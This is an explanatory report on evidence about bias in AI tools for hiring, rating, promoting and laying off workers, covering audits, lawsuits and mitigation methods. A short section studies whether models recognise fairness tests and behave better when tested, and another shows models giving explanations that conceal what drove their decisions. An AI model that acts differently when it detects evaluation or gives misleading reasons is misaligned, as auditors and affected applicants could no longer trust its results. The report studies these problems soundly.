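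A design mistake in Vohra and Ravikiran's study made rewording the instructions seem to matter far more than it did. With one new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, a gap almost seven times as large as the advantage Black applicants had in the main hiring test. But the schedule that assigned names had given Black applicants weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for White applicants. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

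### Do models recognise the test?

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Lukk offers this as one of three explanations for the equal splits in the charity study. The others are that the requests resembled bias tests in the models' training data, and that people with identical needs should get the same amount. Lukk notes that the models rarely split money equally between people whose needs had different causes, which suggests that they were reacting to race and gender in particular. But the cause of a person's need, unlike their name, is a reason to treat them differently.

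Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of these too, so the ties were not specific to race.

To measure whether models recognized fairness tests, researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. When given a list of answers, the models chose "fairness test" for every group of identical applications with names associated with different races. They also chose it for 74% of mixed-quality groups that contained no racial or gender comparison, so the list probably suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the identical groups as fairness tests, but only 2% of the disguised groups and 0% of single applications.

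Recognition is therefore a serious problem for audits that show identical applications side by side. It is less likely to explain disagreements between audits that show one application at a time, including the two audits of GPT-3.5. However, a model's later statements about a request may not reveal what influenced its decision.

### Neutral because it barely judges

A tool that gives every applicant 92 out of 100 has an impact ratio of 1.0 but is useless for choosing between them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* found something close to this in the free version of Grok 3. For two of three résumés, adding a name did not change its average score for any combination of race and gender. But when the study tested whether the model could match résumés to a human-resources job, it gave 92 to the human-resources candidate, 92 to a call-centre manager from banking and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave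 them 83, 61 and 24.

Grok's scores did change with the résumé's vocabulary. It gave a service worker with no finance experience 15 out of 100 for a finance director's job. When the résumé included finance terms in irrelevant places, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital, the score rose to 92. An audit that changed only the names would have made Grok look like one of the fairest models in the study.

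Castleman and colleagues test models' competence without needing to know how anyone performed in the job. They start with a résumé that meets a job's requirements, then remove some required qualifications or add some preferred ones, so they know which version is better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better version 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the other models made more mistakes. Real candidates usually have different strengths, so a high score on this test is only a minimum requirement.

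### What a credible audit should report

An audit should test the decision the employer will make. If the software will rank 500 applicants and a recruiter will read the top 50, the audit should rank applicants and apply the same cutoff, using the employer's instructions, reasoning setting and tie-breaking rule. It should state the exact model version and the date, and cover each kind of job separately.

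An audit report should give the selection rates and the number of applications behind them, along with the ratio or gap. It should state how many comparisons the auditor made and how large a gap the test could have missed. It should also show that each group's applications were equally strong, how much the order of candidates affected the results, and how often the tool picked the better-qualified applicant. A useful finding might read: "For warehouse jobs, the tool advanced 41.0% of 5,000 applications with White names and 40.6% of the same applications with Black names. The data rule out a gap larger than 1.5 points. In a separate test, the tool chose the better-qualified applicant in 94% of pairs."

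## Are tools that rate, monitor and dismiss employees biased?

Some of these tools are probably biased, but researchers have tested far fewer management tools than hiring tools, and most of the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is about the people whose judgments the software uses. Managers at a large retailer underrated women's potential, and customers of a home-services platform gave non-White workers slightly lower ratings, which reduced their pay. Language models choosing between a man and a woman tend to pick the woman slightly more often for a promotion, but show no clear gender gap when choosing whom to lay off.

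Software can also create a gap itself, because employees who took medical leave or need extra breaks can score lower on activity targets even if the software uses no health data. That is the main claim in a lawsuit that 26 employees brought against Meta in July 2026.

### Performance ratings

An AI rating tool may score an employee's work directly, or summarise what managers, colleagues and customers have written about her. Reworked, a trade publication, describes a company whose managers used to review some of each week's customer-support tickets. Software now analyses every ticket daily and scores how the employee handled it.

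Scoring every ticket reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a manager's score for each ticket is off by about 10 points in a random direction. Over 100 tickets the errors mostly cancel out, and the average is off by only about 1 point. If software takes 2 points off every ticket written in a non-native speaker's English, the average will be 2 points too low no matter how many tickets it scores.

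Language models can rate some kinds of work more accurately than people do. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each rater learned how a worker had done on one page out of ten, and how workers did on average, then estimated the worker's score for all ten pages. Human raters gave about 10 points more out of 100 when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini gave almost the same ratings either way. Its estimates were closer to the workers' actual scores than the human ones by about 9 points without the bonus and 13 points with it.

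That advantage depended on having a clear measure of performance. Rilke and Sliwka also asked the model to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500, a list of large US companies, and to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth. It gave that rating to 0.2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model learned to rate leniently from the way people write about leaders. If so, it could also have learned from those texts to describe men and women differently, but the researchers did not test for gender or racial bias.

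Textio, which sells software for writing feedback, did find gendered wording in an early version of ChatGPT. In its analysis of real feedback to more than 25,000 people, reviewers more often described men as ambitious and confident, and women as collaborative, helpful and opinionated. The reviews ChatGPT wrote had the same pattern. When Textio asked it to rewrite feedback with less bias, it made the feedback more formal instead. Textio had a commercial interest in the result and that version is long out of date, but ChatGPT-5 also chose different adjectives for men and women in the 2026 test with Italian graduates. The wording matters most if another tool later searches the reviews for signs of leadership.

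Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* also discusses the risk that a summarising tool may repeat unfair criticism that a sensible manager would ignore. Managers don't always ignore such criticism, so it is fair to compare reviews written with the tool to those managers write without it.

### Customer ratings

On many platforms, customers rate workers. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) examines a North American platform that sends workers to customers' homes and used customer ratings to calculate workers' pay. Under a five-star scale, White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-White workers 4.72, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. For the same work, non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned.

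About 85% of customers gave five stars, so even a gap of 0.07 stars between averages could have a large effect on pay. For example, if a platform paid more to everyone with an average of at least 4.75, a worker with the average rating for White workers would get the higher pay, but a worker with the average for non-White workers would not. Someone who audited only the pay formula would find nothing wrong, because it applies the same cutoff to every worker.

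The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. Botelho and colleagues no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. Their explanation is that customers who were happy with a non-White worker could still give him four stars out of five, but on the new scale they could only rate the work as good or bad.

A two-point scale could also hide a real difference in the quality of work. To test this, the researchers ran online experiments in which people rated identical work on different scales. The racial gap was again larger on the five-star scale, mainly among participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality. This makes bias the more likely explanation for the gap on the platform too.

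The size of the improvement is less certain because the estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison on one platform, and something else may have changed at the same time. Rice Business describes the gap as eliminated for new workers, perhaps because established workers' old star ratings still counted. The study also covered only men, as the researchers acknowledge in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*.

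### Promotion

A promotion tool would probably rely on managers' ratings, and *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) found bias in a widely used kind of rating. The study covered 29,809 management-track employees of a large retailer between 2009 and 2015, whose managers rated them low, medium or high on past performance and future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. The company was also 13% less likely to promote women, and the difference in potential ratings accounts for up to half of that gap.

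The women's later performance did not justify their lower potential ratings. Compared with men who had the same ratings, women earned higher performance ratings the following year and were less likely to leave. Managers still rated the women's potential lower.

Benson and colleagues also considered whether the promotion gap arose because women were turning promotions down. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the gap remained among older employees, who are less likely to have young children, and for promotions that did not involve moving. Managers also don't seem to have inflated women's performance ratings, since women had higher sales than men where the researchers could measure sales. Managers may have given men higher potential ratings partly to keep them, because men were more likely to quit when the company passed them over.

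A model trained on this company's promotions would learn to give potential ratings a lot of weight. MIT Sloan reports that employees with high rather than medium potential ratings were 75% more likely to be promoted, while the same difference in performance ratings went with only a 27% higher chance. Suppose an employee rated medium on both has a 10% chance of promotion. A man with high potential and medium performance would have a 17.5% chance, and a woman with medium potential and high performance would have a 12.7% chance. The model would rank the man first even if its inputs did not include sex, although the woman has been doing better work.

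Benson and colleagues calculated that ignoring ratings of employees' potential would nearly close the promotion gap, but the people promoted would perform worse in their new jobs, because the ratings contain useful information as well as bias.

A newer study, *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026), found smaller differences among 20,199 employees of a wholesale company operating in more than 30 European and Asian countries. Men's potential ratings were 0.22 standard deviations higher than women's, and their performance ratings were 0.05 higher. Over the next year or so, the company promoted 4.38% of the men and 3.78% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.86. The company promoted men and women with the same ratings at about the same rate, so most of the promotion gap came from the difference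 in ratings.

The gaps in ratings were no longer statistically significant once Kordsmeyer and colleagues accounted for which of the company's 43 subcompanies each person worked in. This suggests that women more often worked in subcompanies that rated everybody lower. A tool that ranked employees across the whole company would put those women at a disadvantage even if every manager had rated men and women fairly. Ranking people within each subcompany would largely avoid this.

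Records that look objective can be skewed too. In *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, Bircan, Friebel and Stahl analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution that promoted fewer women early in their careers. Differences in who led the project teams were crucial in explaining the gap. A tool that accurately counted the projects each employee had led could still pass on any unfairness in how managers had assigned them.

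### Whom would a language model promote or lay off?

Language models add their own biases to these decisions. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. In the promotion test, a model read managers' evaluations of two employees, one labelled as a man and the other as a woman, and chose which to promote. Rozado then swapped the names and gender labels and repeated the test, so that differences between the evaluations could not favour either sex.

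Across 12 situations in which being chosen was good, including promotion, a university place and a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. The preference was statistically significant for most of the models and in every situation except two medical ones. Across 12 situations in which being chosen was bad, including layoffs and evictions, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time. Only one of these situations, deciding who was at fault in a couple's argument, showed a significant gender gap, with the models blaming men more often.

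Rozado's models chose women 56.4% of the time and men 43.6%, an impact ratio of 0.77, which would fail the four-fifths rule. But the models had to choose one of the two candidates, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap, as it did in Chen and Xiao's résumé test. Removing the line that stated each person's gender, while keeping the names, reduced the women's share to 54.1% and raised the ratio to 0.85.

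Each situation had about 2,000 decisions, enough to measure the women's share to within roughly two percentage points. But each model made only 100 of those decisions, so the share for any one model could be off by about ten points. An employer therefore can't conclude from this study that the model it uses would treat men and women equally in a layoff.

The order of the two employees mattered about as much as their gender. In the favourable situations, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time, but order had little or no effect in the unfavourable ones. Race mattered less. The models chose White employees very slightly less often for favourable outcomes, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity. There was no significant racial gap for unfavourable outcomes.

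Other evidence also suggests that a model can treat people differently at the top and bottom of a ranking. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out* had GPT evaluate identical start-up pitches under different founders' names about 26,000 times. The model avoided ranking founders from under-represented minorities last, but did not make them more likely to win. Testing a tool only on promotions is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat people in layoffs.

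Rozado's evaluations were also much simpler than real personnel files. Language models wrote them, and each choice was between only two people. Real evaluations may describe men and women differently, and swapping the names would not remove those differences.

### Activity targets

Some tools measure workers' activity instead of collecting opinions about them. Algorithmic monitoring is probably heaviest in warehouses and call centres, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers. Software there calculates each worker's productivity rate and tracks her pace in real time.

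The bias can come from how the software counts hours when it calculates a worker's rate. Suppose a warehouse expects 100 items an hour over a ten-hour shift. A pregnant worker handles 105 items an hour but takes two extra 20-minute breaks, so she works for 9 hours and 20 minutes and handles 980 items. The software has no record of her pregnancy. If it divides 980 by the ten hours of the shift, her rate is 98 and she misses the target. If it divides by the time she worked, her rate is 105 and she beats it.

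The same thing can happen to an employee who needs breaks to take medication or manage pain. If people get slower at a task with age but make fewer mistakes, a tool that counts only speed will underrate older workers. In call centres, a tool that uses speech software may give an employee too low a score if it mishears what she says to a customer.

A speed target that some groups miss more often is not always unfair, because an employer may have a good reason to measure speed. Its fairness depends on whether the job requires that pace, measured in that way. The arithmetic shows how a target can disadvantage people, but not how often this happens, and published comparisons of monitored workers by disability, pregnancy or age are hard to find.

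Monitoring can also help the workers it covers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* cites research in which monitoring made women doing gig work (short jobs through an app) feel safer.

### Scheduling and pay

A scheduling tool predicts demand and decides who gets which shift, delivery or client. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, describes platforms whose algorithms allocate jobs and determine pay, with extra incentives to work at peak hours and during festivals. One interviewee said workers often complained that newcomers got more orders and better pay than experienced workers.

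Peak-hour bonuses can create a pay gap even when everyone gets the same rates. Suppose two couriers each work 20 hours a week at 100 rupees an hour, with a 30% bonus in the evening. One works ten of her hours in the evening and earns 2,300 rupees. The other looks after her children in the evening, so she works only during the day and earns 2,000 rupees, or 13% less. If more women than men have to avoid evening work, women will earn less on average. The platform could reasonably reply that evening work is worth more to it, so the dispute would be about whether the size of the bonus is justified.

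Outsiders rarely have the data to check whether these tools are biased. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), researchers and drivers spent two years auditing Uber's pay and pricing, using data that drivers had obtained through legal requests for their own records, and found several harmful trends. A trend that lowers every driver's pay isn't bias between groups, but workers could use the same method to look for such bias if enough of them shared their records along with their sex, race and age.

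Pay can also depend on advice from a chatbot. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether language models answered differently, including on job salaries, when a user's writing contained clues to their identity. Race, gender and age all had consistent effects. An employee who asks what raise to request could therefore get a lower figure than a colleague in the same job because of how she phrased the question. Here the employee uses the model, unlike in the case of the lower pay offers that Gerszberg and colleagues found.

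### Discipline and dismissal

Dismissal tools usually rely on data from earlier stages, and a small gap in scores can become a large gap in dismissals. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and women's average is 0.22 standard deviations lower than men's, as it was for ratings of potential at the wholesale company. A cutoff that dismisses the lowest-scoring 10% of men will then dismiss 14.4% of women. For performance ratings, where the gap was 0.05, a cutoff set the same way will dismiss 10.9% of women. These figures are rough because the company's real ratings had only three or four levels.

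How biased a tool appears depends a lot on whether an auditor compares the rates at which employees are dismissed or the rates at which they are kept. In the example based on potential, women are 44% more likely than men to lose their jobs. But the employer keeps 85.6% of the women and 90% of the men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.95. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the employees who stayed would see no problem.

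Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that Meta chose them for layoffs using "a constellation of internal artificial-intelligence systems", according to the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). According to Butzel's *AI on the Layoff List*, the alleged inputs included keystroke and activity monitoring, performance rankings and each employee's AI token usage, a measure of how much text they exchange with AI tools.

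The employees argue that people on medical or family leave can't build up activity, and that a disability may reduce how much someone builds up. They do not allege that Meta gave the software medical information. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one employee says that her score for adopting AI fell after her leave because the system treated her absence as a gap instead of excluding it. For example, if a system adds up token usage over 26 weeks, an employee who takes eight weeks of leave will score 31% lower than a colleague who uses AI as much when at work. Averaging over the weeks each person worked would remove the difference.

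Meta says its business leaders, not AI, chose whom to lay off, using documented, neutral criteria. On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs, though he said the case raised "serious questions". He left open the possibility of an injunction after the parties had presented evidence about the criteria and systems Meta used, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. The ruling did not decide whether AI chose the employees or whether the choices were biased. OECD's *Meta Sued for AI-Driven Layoff Discrimination Against Employees* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the use of AI as fact, but it relies on news coverage and its summary is AI-generated.

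Both sides could be partly right. A manager who picks names from a ranked list makes the selection, but the ranking may determine whom she considers.

The 26 plaintiffs are only about 0.3% of those laid off, so their number doesn't help show a pattern. A comparison of layoff rates would be much better evidence. If 5% of Meta's workforce had recently taken protected leave, and leave made no difference, about 400 of the 8,000 people laid off would have taken it. If the real number were 800, people who had taken leave would have lost their jobs about twice as often as everyone else. Meta could still try to show that something else explained the difference, such as cuts to particular teams.

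### Which hiring findings apply to employees?

Most findings about how bias gets into hiring tools also apply to tools that rate, monitor and dismiss employees. A model can copy biased ratings as easily as biased hiring decisions, and details in a personnel file, like those in a résumé, can act as proxies for protected traits. Results can also depend on the cutoff, the order of the candidates and whether the model must choose between them.

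The size and direction of the differences found in name-swapping tests don't carry over to tools that manage employees. A short résumé contains little besides the qualifications and the name. A promotion tool may have months of sales, ratings and comments, and the manager who reads its output knows the employee. This extra information could make a name matter less, but it could also bring in other people's biases. Models' stated opinions are an even weaker guide. In *BiasLab*, ten models leaned towards women as managers and towards treating people with employment gaps as equally capable, but a system that adds up activity would mark down an employment gap whatever the model's opinion.

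Matched pairs are also harder to use, because a researcher can send an employer two invented applicants but can't give a manager two invented employees to supervise for a year. The software is easier to test. A vendor could change the name and pronouns throughout an employee's file and score it again, or exclude a period of leave from both the activity counted and the time over which it is measured. Neither test would correct a biased rating already in the file or show how the manager would use the new score.

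Employers almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, but they can follow employees whom they rated poorly or did not promote, as long as those employees stay. Benson and colleagues needed the company's yearly ratings of the same people to show that managers had underrated women's potential.

Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. The gap in promotion rates at the wholesale company was only just statistically significant, even with more than 20,000 employees. At the same rates, a company with 500 employees would promote about 12 men and 9 women in a year, far too few to distinguish bias from chance.

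## Do hidden names, instructions, model edits or human review reduce bias?

Hiding names and editing the model have both reduced bias in experiments. Instructions to avoid bias have worked only in simple tests, and human reviewers have mostly left a tool's bias uncorrected. But a language model can often infer an applicant's ethnic background without a name, and few employers can edit the model they use. Adjusting scores or cutoffs by group would close gaps directly, but US law largely forbids it for race and sex.

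### Hiding names

Hiding names works best when the name itself causes the bias. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) had tech professionals rate real applicants for a web developer job. The raters scored women substantially lower than men when they could see names, but scored them equally when names were hidden.

Hiding a name also removes any advantage it gives an applicant. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit slightly favoured Black and female names. An employer that hid names from one of these models would treat applicants more equally, but would probably advance slightly fewer Black and female applicants than before.

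The bigger problem is that the rest of the résumé can still suggest an applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 invented résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a man might build computers as a hobby. This produced 4,000 versions without changing the qualifications for each job.

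The tested models could guess ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.91 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity about as well from languages alone as from all the details, but its score fell to 0.13 without any of them. It needed the activities, volunteering and hobbies to identify gender.

The added details also affected which groups did well. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each version with the original résumé, which lacked these details. The win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually came first, while Indian applicants did worst. When the models instead scored each résumé out of 100, Malay women ranked lowest.

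The models agreed on the order of the eight groups far more than chance would explain, although chance alone would produce some gap between the best and the worst. Relevance to the job can't fully explain the results either, though some details, such as a robotics club, might suggest technical skill. When only the stated language differed, the version with Chinese won most often in all four models that the researchers tested this way, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

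Deleting the languages too may not hide an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao tested this with their Sydney résumés, all of which listed only English. The models still identified the intended background from the paragraph on activities and interests in 75.7% of cases. They were right every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the best model was right 69.0% of the time and the worst 8.6%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five backgrounds. An employer could delete that paragraph as well, but would then lose any information it contained about the applicant's skills.

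### Why a correct guess does not prove bias

Chen and Xiao's models could usually identify an applicant's background, but any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100 in the scoring test described earlier.

These two results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the first, the researchers asked the model to name the applicant's background, so it used every available clue. In the second, they asked how well the applicant suited the job, and the model may have given those clues almost no weight. Similarly, a recruiter who reads the name Nguyen can probably guess that the applicant's family is Vietnamese and still judge her fairly.

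A tool can also disadvantage a group without identifying it, for example by marking down employment gaps. An auditor therefore has to compare a model's decisions to find out whether they are biased. Testing whether the model can guess a trait can show only that bias is possible.

The score result doesn't show that the models are unbiased, though. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every applicant, so shortlisting rates couldn't differ between groups. Small score differences can also decide who gets an interview when applicants are nearly equal, which may be partly why Tan and colleagues found larger effects. Tan and colleagues also included languages, and their main scoring test counted how often each group shared the top score for a job.

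Removing names from real applications does not remove every gap. Anzenberg and colleagues still found gaps in general models' results, though differences in qualifications could explain some of them.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

An employer can add a sentence to a model's instructions telling it to ignore race and gender. This is easy to do, and earlier studies found that it worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested whether it still works when the instructions look more like those an employer would write.

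They used real résumés for information technology jobs, changing the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They asked each model whether to interview the applicant. The researchers tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. In two of the four, they also explicitly told the model not to favour disadvantaged groups.

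In the simple version of the test, gaps between groups were about two percentage points at most. The researchers then added realistic details:

- the employer's name and the location of the job
- a description of the company's culture, copied from its public careers page
- in some tests, a demand to accept only about the top 10% of candidates

With these details, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points, averaged over the four instructions. They always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small, a model anyone can download, grew from 2 points to 11. In realistic tests, the model advanced about 40% of applicants. An 11-point gap around that average would mean advancing roughly 45% of Black applicants and 34% of White ones. The impact ratio would be about 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

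GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta and the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models gave brief reasons first, then came back when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. An employer could easily test one version of its instructions, find no bias, and then create a gap with a small change.

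The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page. Those passages, which mention people from all backgrounds, might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. A description of Palantir and a job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. It accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that her military and government experience would transfer to a private company. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because that experience might not suit a technology company. Each explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one.

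Asking models for reasons did not reliably reduce bias in Singapore either. When Tan and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning in two or three sentences before each decision, the average gap between the best and worst groups in head-to-head comparisons rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, and chance could explain the overall change.

Karvonen and Marks included one of their instructions in every realistic test they ran. The instructions did not prevent the gaps, but without a realistic test that omitted them, we cannot tell whether they made the gaps larger or smaller. The tests also covered only one kind of job, usually left out a detailed job description, and used models from 2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in newer models, but their short instructions did not describe an employer.

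### Editing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing how a model processes race and gender, instead of instructing it to ignore them. As a language model processes a résumé, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat this list as a position in space. If activations for résumés with White names tend to fall in one region and those for résumés with Black names in another, the direction from one region to the other corresponds to race.

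The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer:

1. Run many texts about each group through the model and calculate the average activation for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that a few very variable ones don't dominate, then scale the result to a length of 1. Call this direction *u*.
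3. Find where each group's average falls along *u*, and take the midpoint between them, *b*.
4. Whenever the model processes an application, move each activation *v* along *u* until it reaches the midpoint.

The last step is:

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

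Suppose each activation had only two numbers that varied equally. The average activation is (5, 5) for White names and (2, 1) for Black names. Subtracting gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the White average is at 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, the Black average is at 2, and the midpoint is 4.5.

Now take one résumé that produces (6, 3) under a White name and (3, −1) under a Black name. The first is at 6.0 along the direction, so the edit moves it back by 1.5:

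(6, 3) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8)

The second is at 1.0, so the edit moves it forward by 3.5:

(3, −1) + 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8)

The two versions are now identical, so the rest of the model processes them the same way. In a real model they would not match exactly, because one direction can't capture every difference between names. Information in other directions, ideally including the applicant's experience, is unchanged.

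The researchers made this edit to four open models. In the realistic tests, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit still worked on résumés. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, which hiding names would not have removed. An earlier attempt by other researchers, which Karvonen and Marks cite, only roughly halved the bias and did not work well with differently worded instructions.

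The table shows two costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Applicants advanced in realistic tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

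The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. But exam scores don't measure whether an edited model still picks the better applicant.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the removal of bias. Removing bias can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups were 12 points apart, raising the lower group to match the higher one would raise the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would need to recheck its cutoff after the edit.

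The biggest obstacle to this edit is that it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a customer can get for an open model but not for GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The developers of those models could make the edit themselves. Karvonen and Marks looked only at Black and White applicants and at men and women, so covering age, disability or another ethnic group would require finding and testing a direction for each.

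### Do reviewers correct biased advice?

Many employers have a person make the final decision, and some laws require human oversight. Human review protects against bias only if the reviewer notices biased advice and does not follow it.

In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers excluded rounds in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining round the participant had picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

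The participants saw recommendations that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had set how often the recommendations favoured each group. The researchers based the moderate levels of bias on tests of real models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
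| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly favoured the other group | 0% | 9% |

People copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. At 90%, they would have selected about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Results for low-status jobs were similar. The advice affected even people who thought it was poor, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

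Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before seeing the résumés. The test appeared to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The main candidates were about equally good, so accepting a recommendation didn't mean choosing a clearly worse candidate, and nobody saw enough rounds to spot a pattern easily. A recruiter might object more often if a biased tool recommended someone obviously worse. But a small bias has the most effect on close decisions, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time would have the same trouble spotting a pattern.

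Professionals followed AI advice less closely but did not remove its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at a task. Some got no AI advice. Others got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans.

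People who used the generic model followed it just as readily as others followed the fair model, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to choose the applicants they preferred.

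In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the software. Their request is reasonable, because requiring a human to review every decision gives the reviewer no way to know which recommendations are wrong.

### Managers who overrule a test

Overruling a tool can also lead to worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red by how likely they were to do well. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

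Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than earlier hires, after adjusting for location, date and other differences. This mattered because the typical worker left after only 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training. Hoffman and colleagues also measured how often managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter.

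The researchers also compared applicants from the same pool. Some green and yellow applicants were passed over for a red one but hired in a later month, and they stayed roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant. At some firms, the researchers could also measure output per hour, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

This was not a randomised experiment. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because every green applicant turned the job down. The pattern held when there were at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely.

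The study did not compare how managers treated women or minorities with how they treated other applicants. "Bias" here includes any mistaken preference, such as liking people who share the manager's hobbies. If the test had underrated some group and managers had mostly been correcting for that, the people they made exceptions for should have stayed longer than the people they passed over. On average, they did not. Managers hiring for more complex jobs may know more that a test misses.

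### Has AI changed who gets hired?

The largest field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%.

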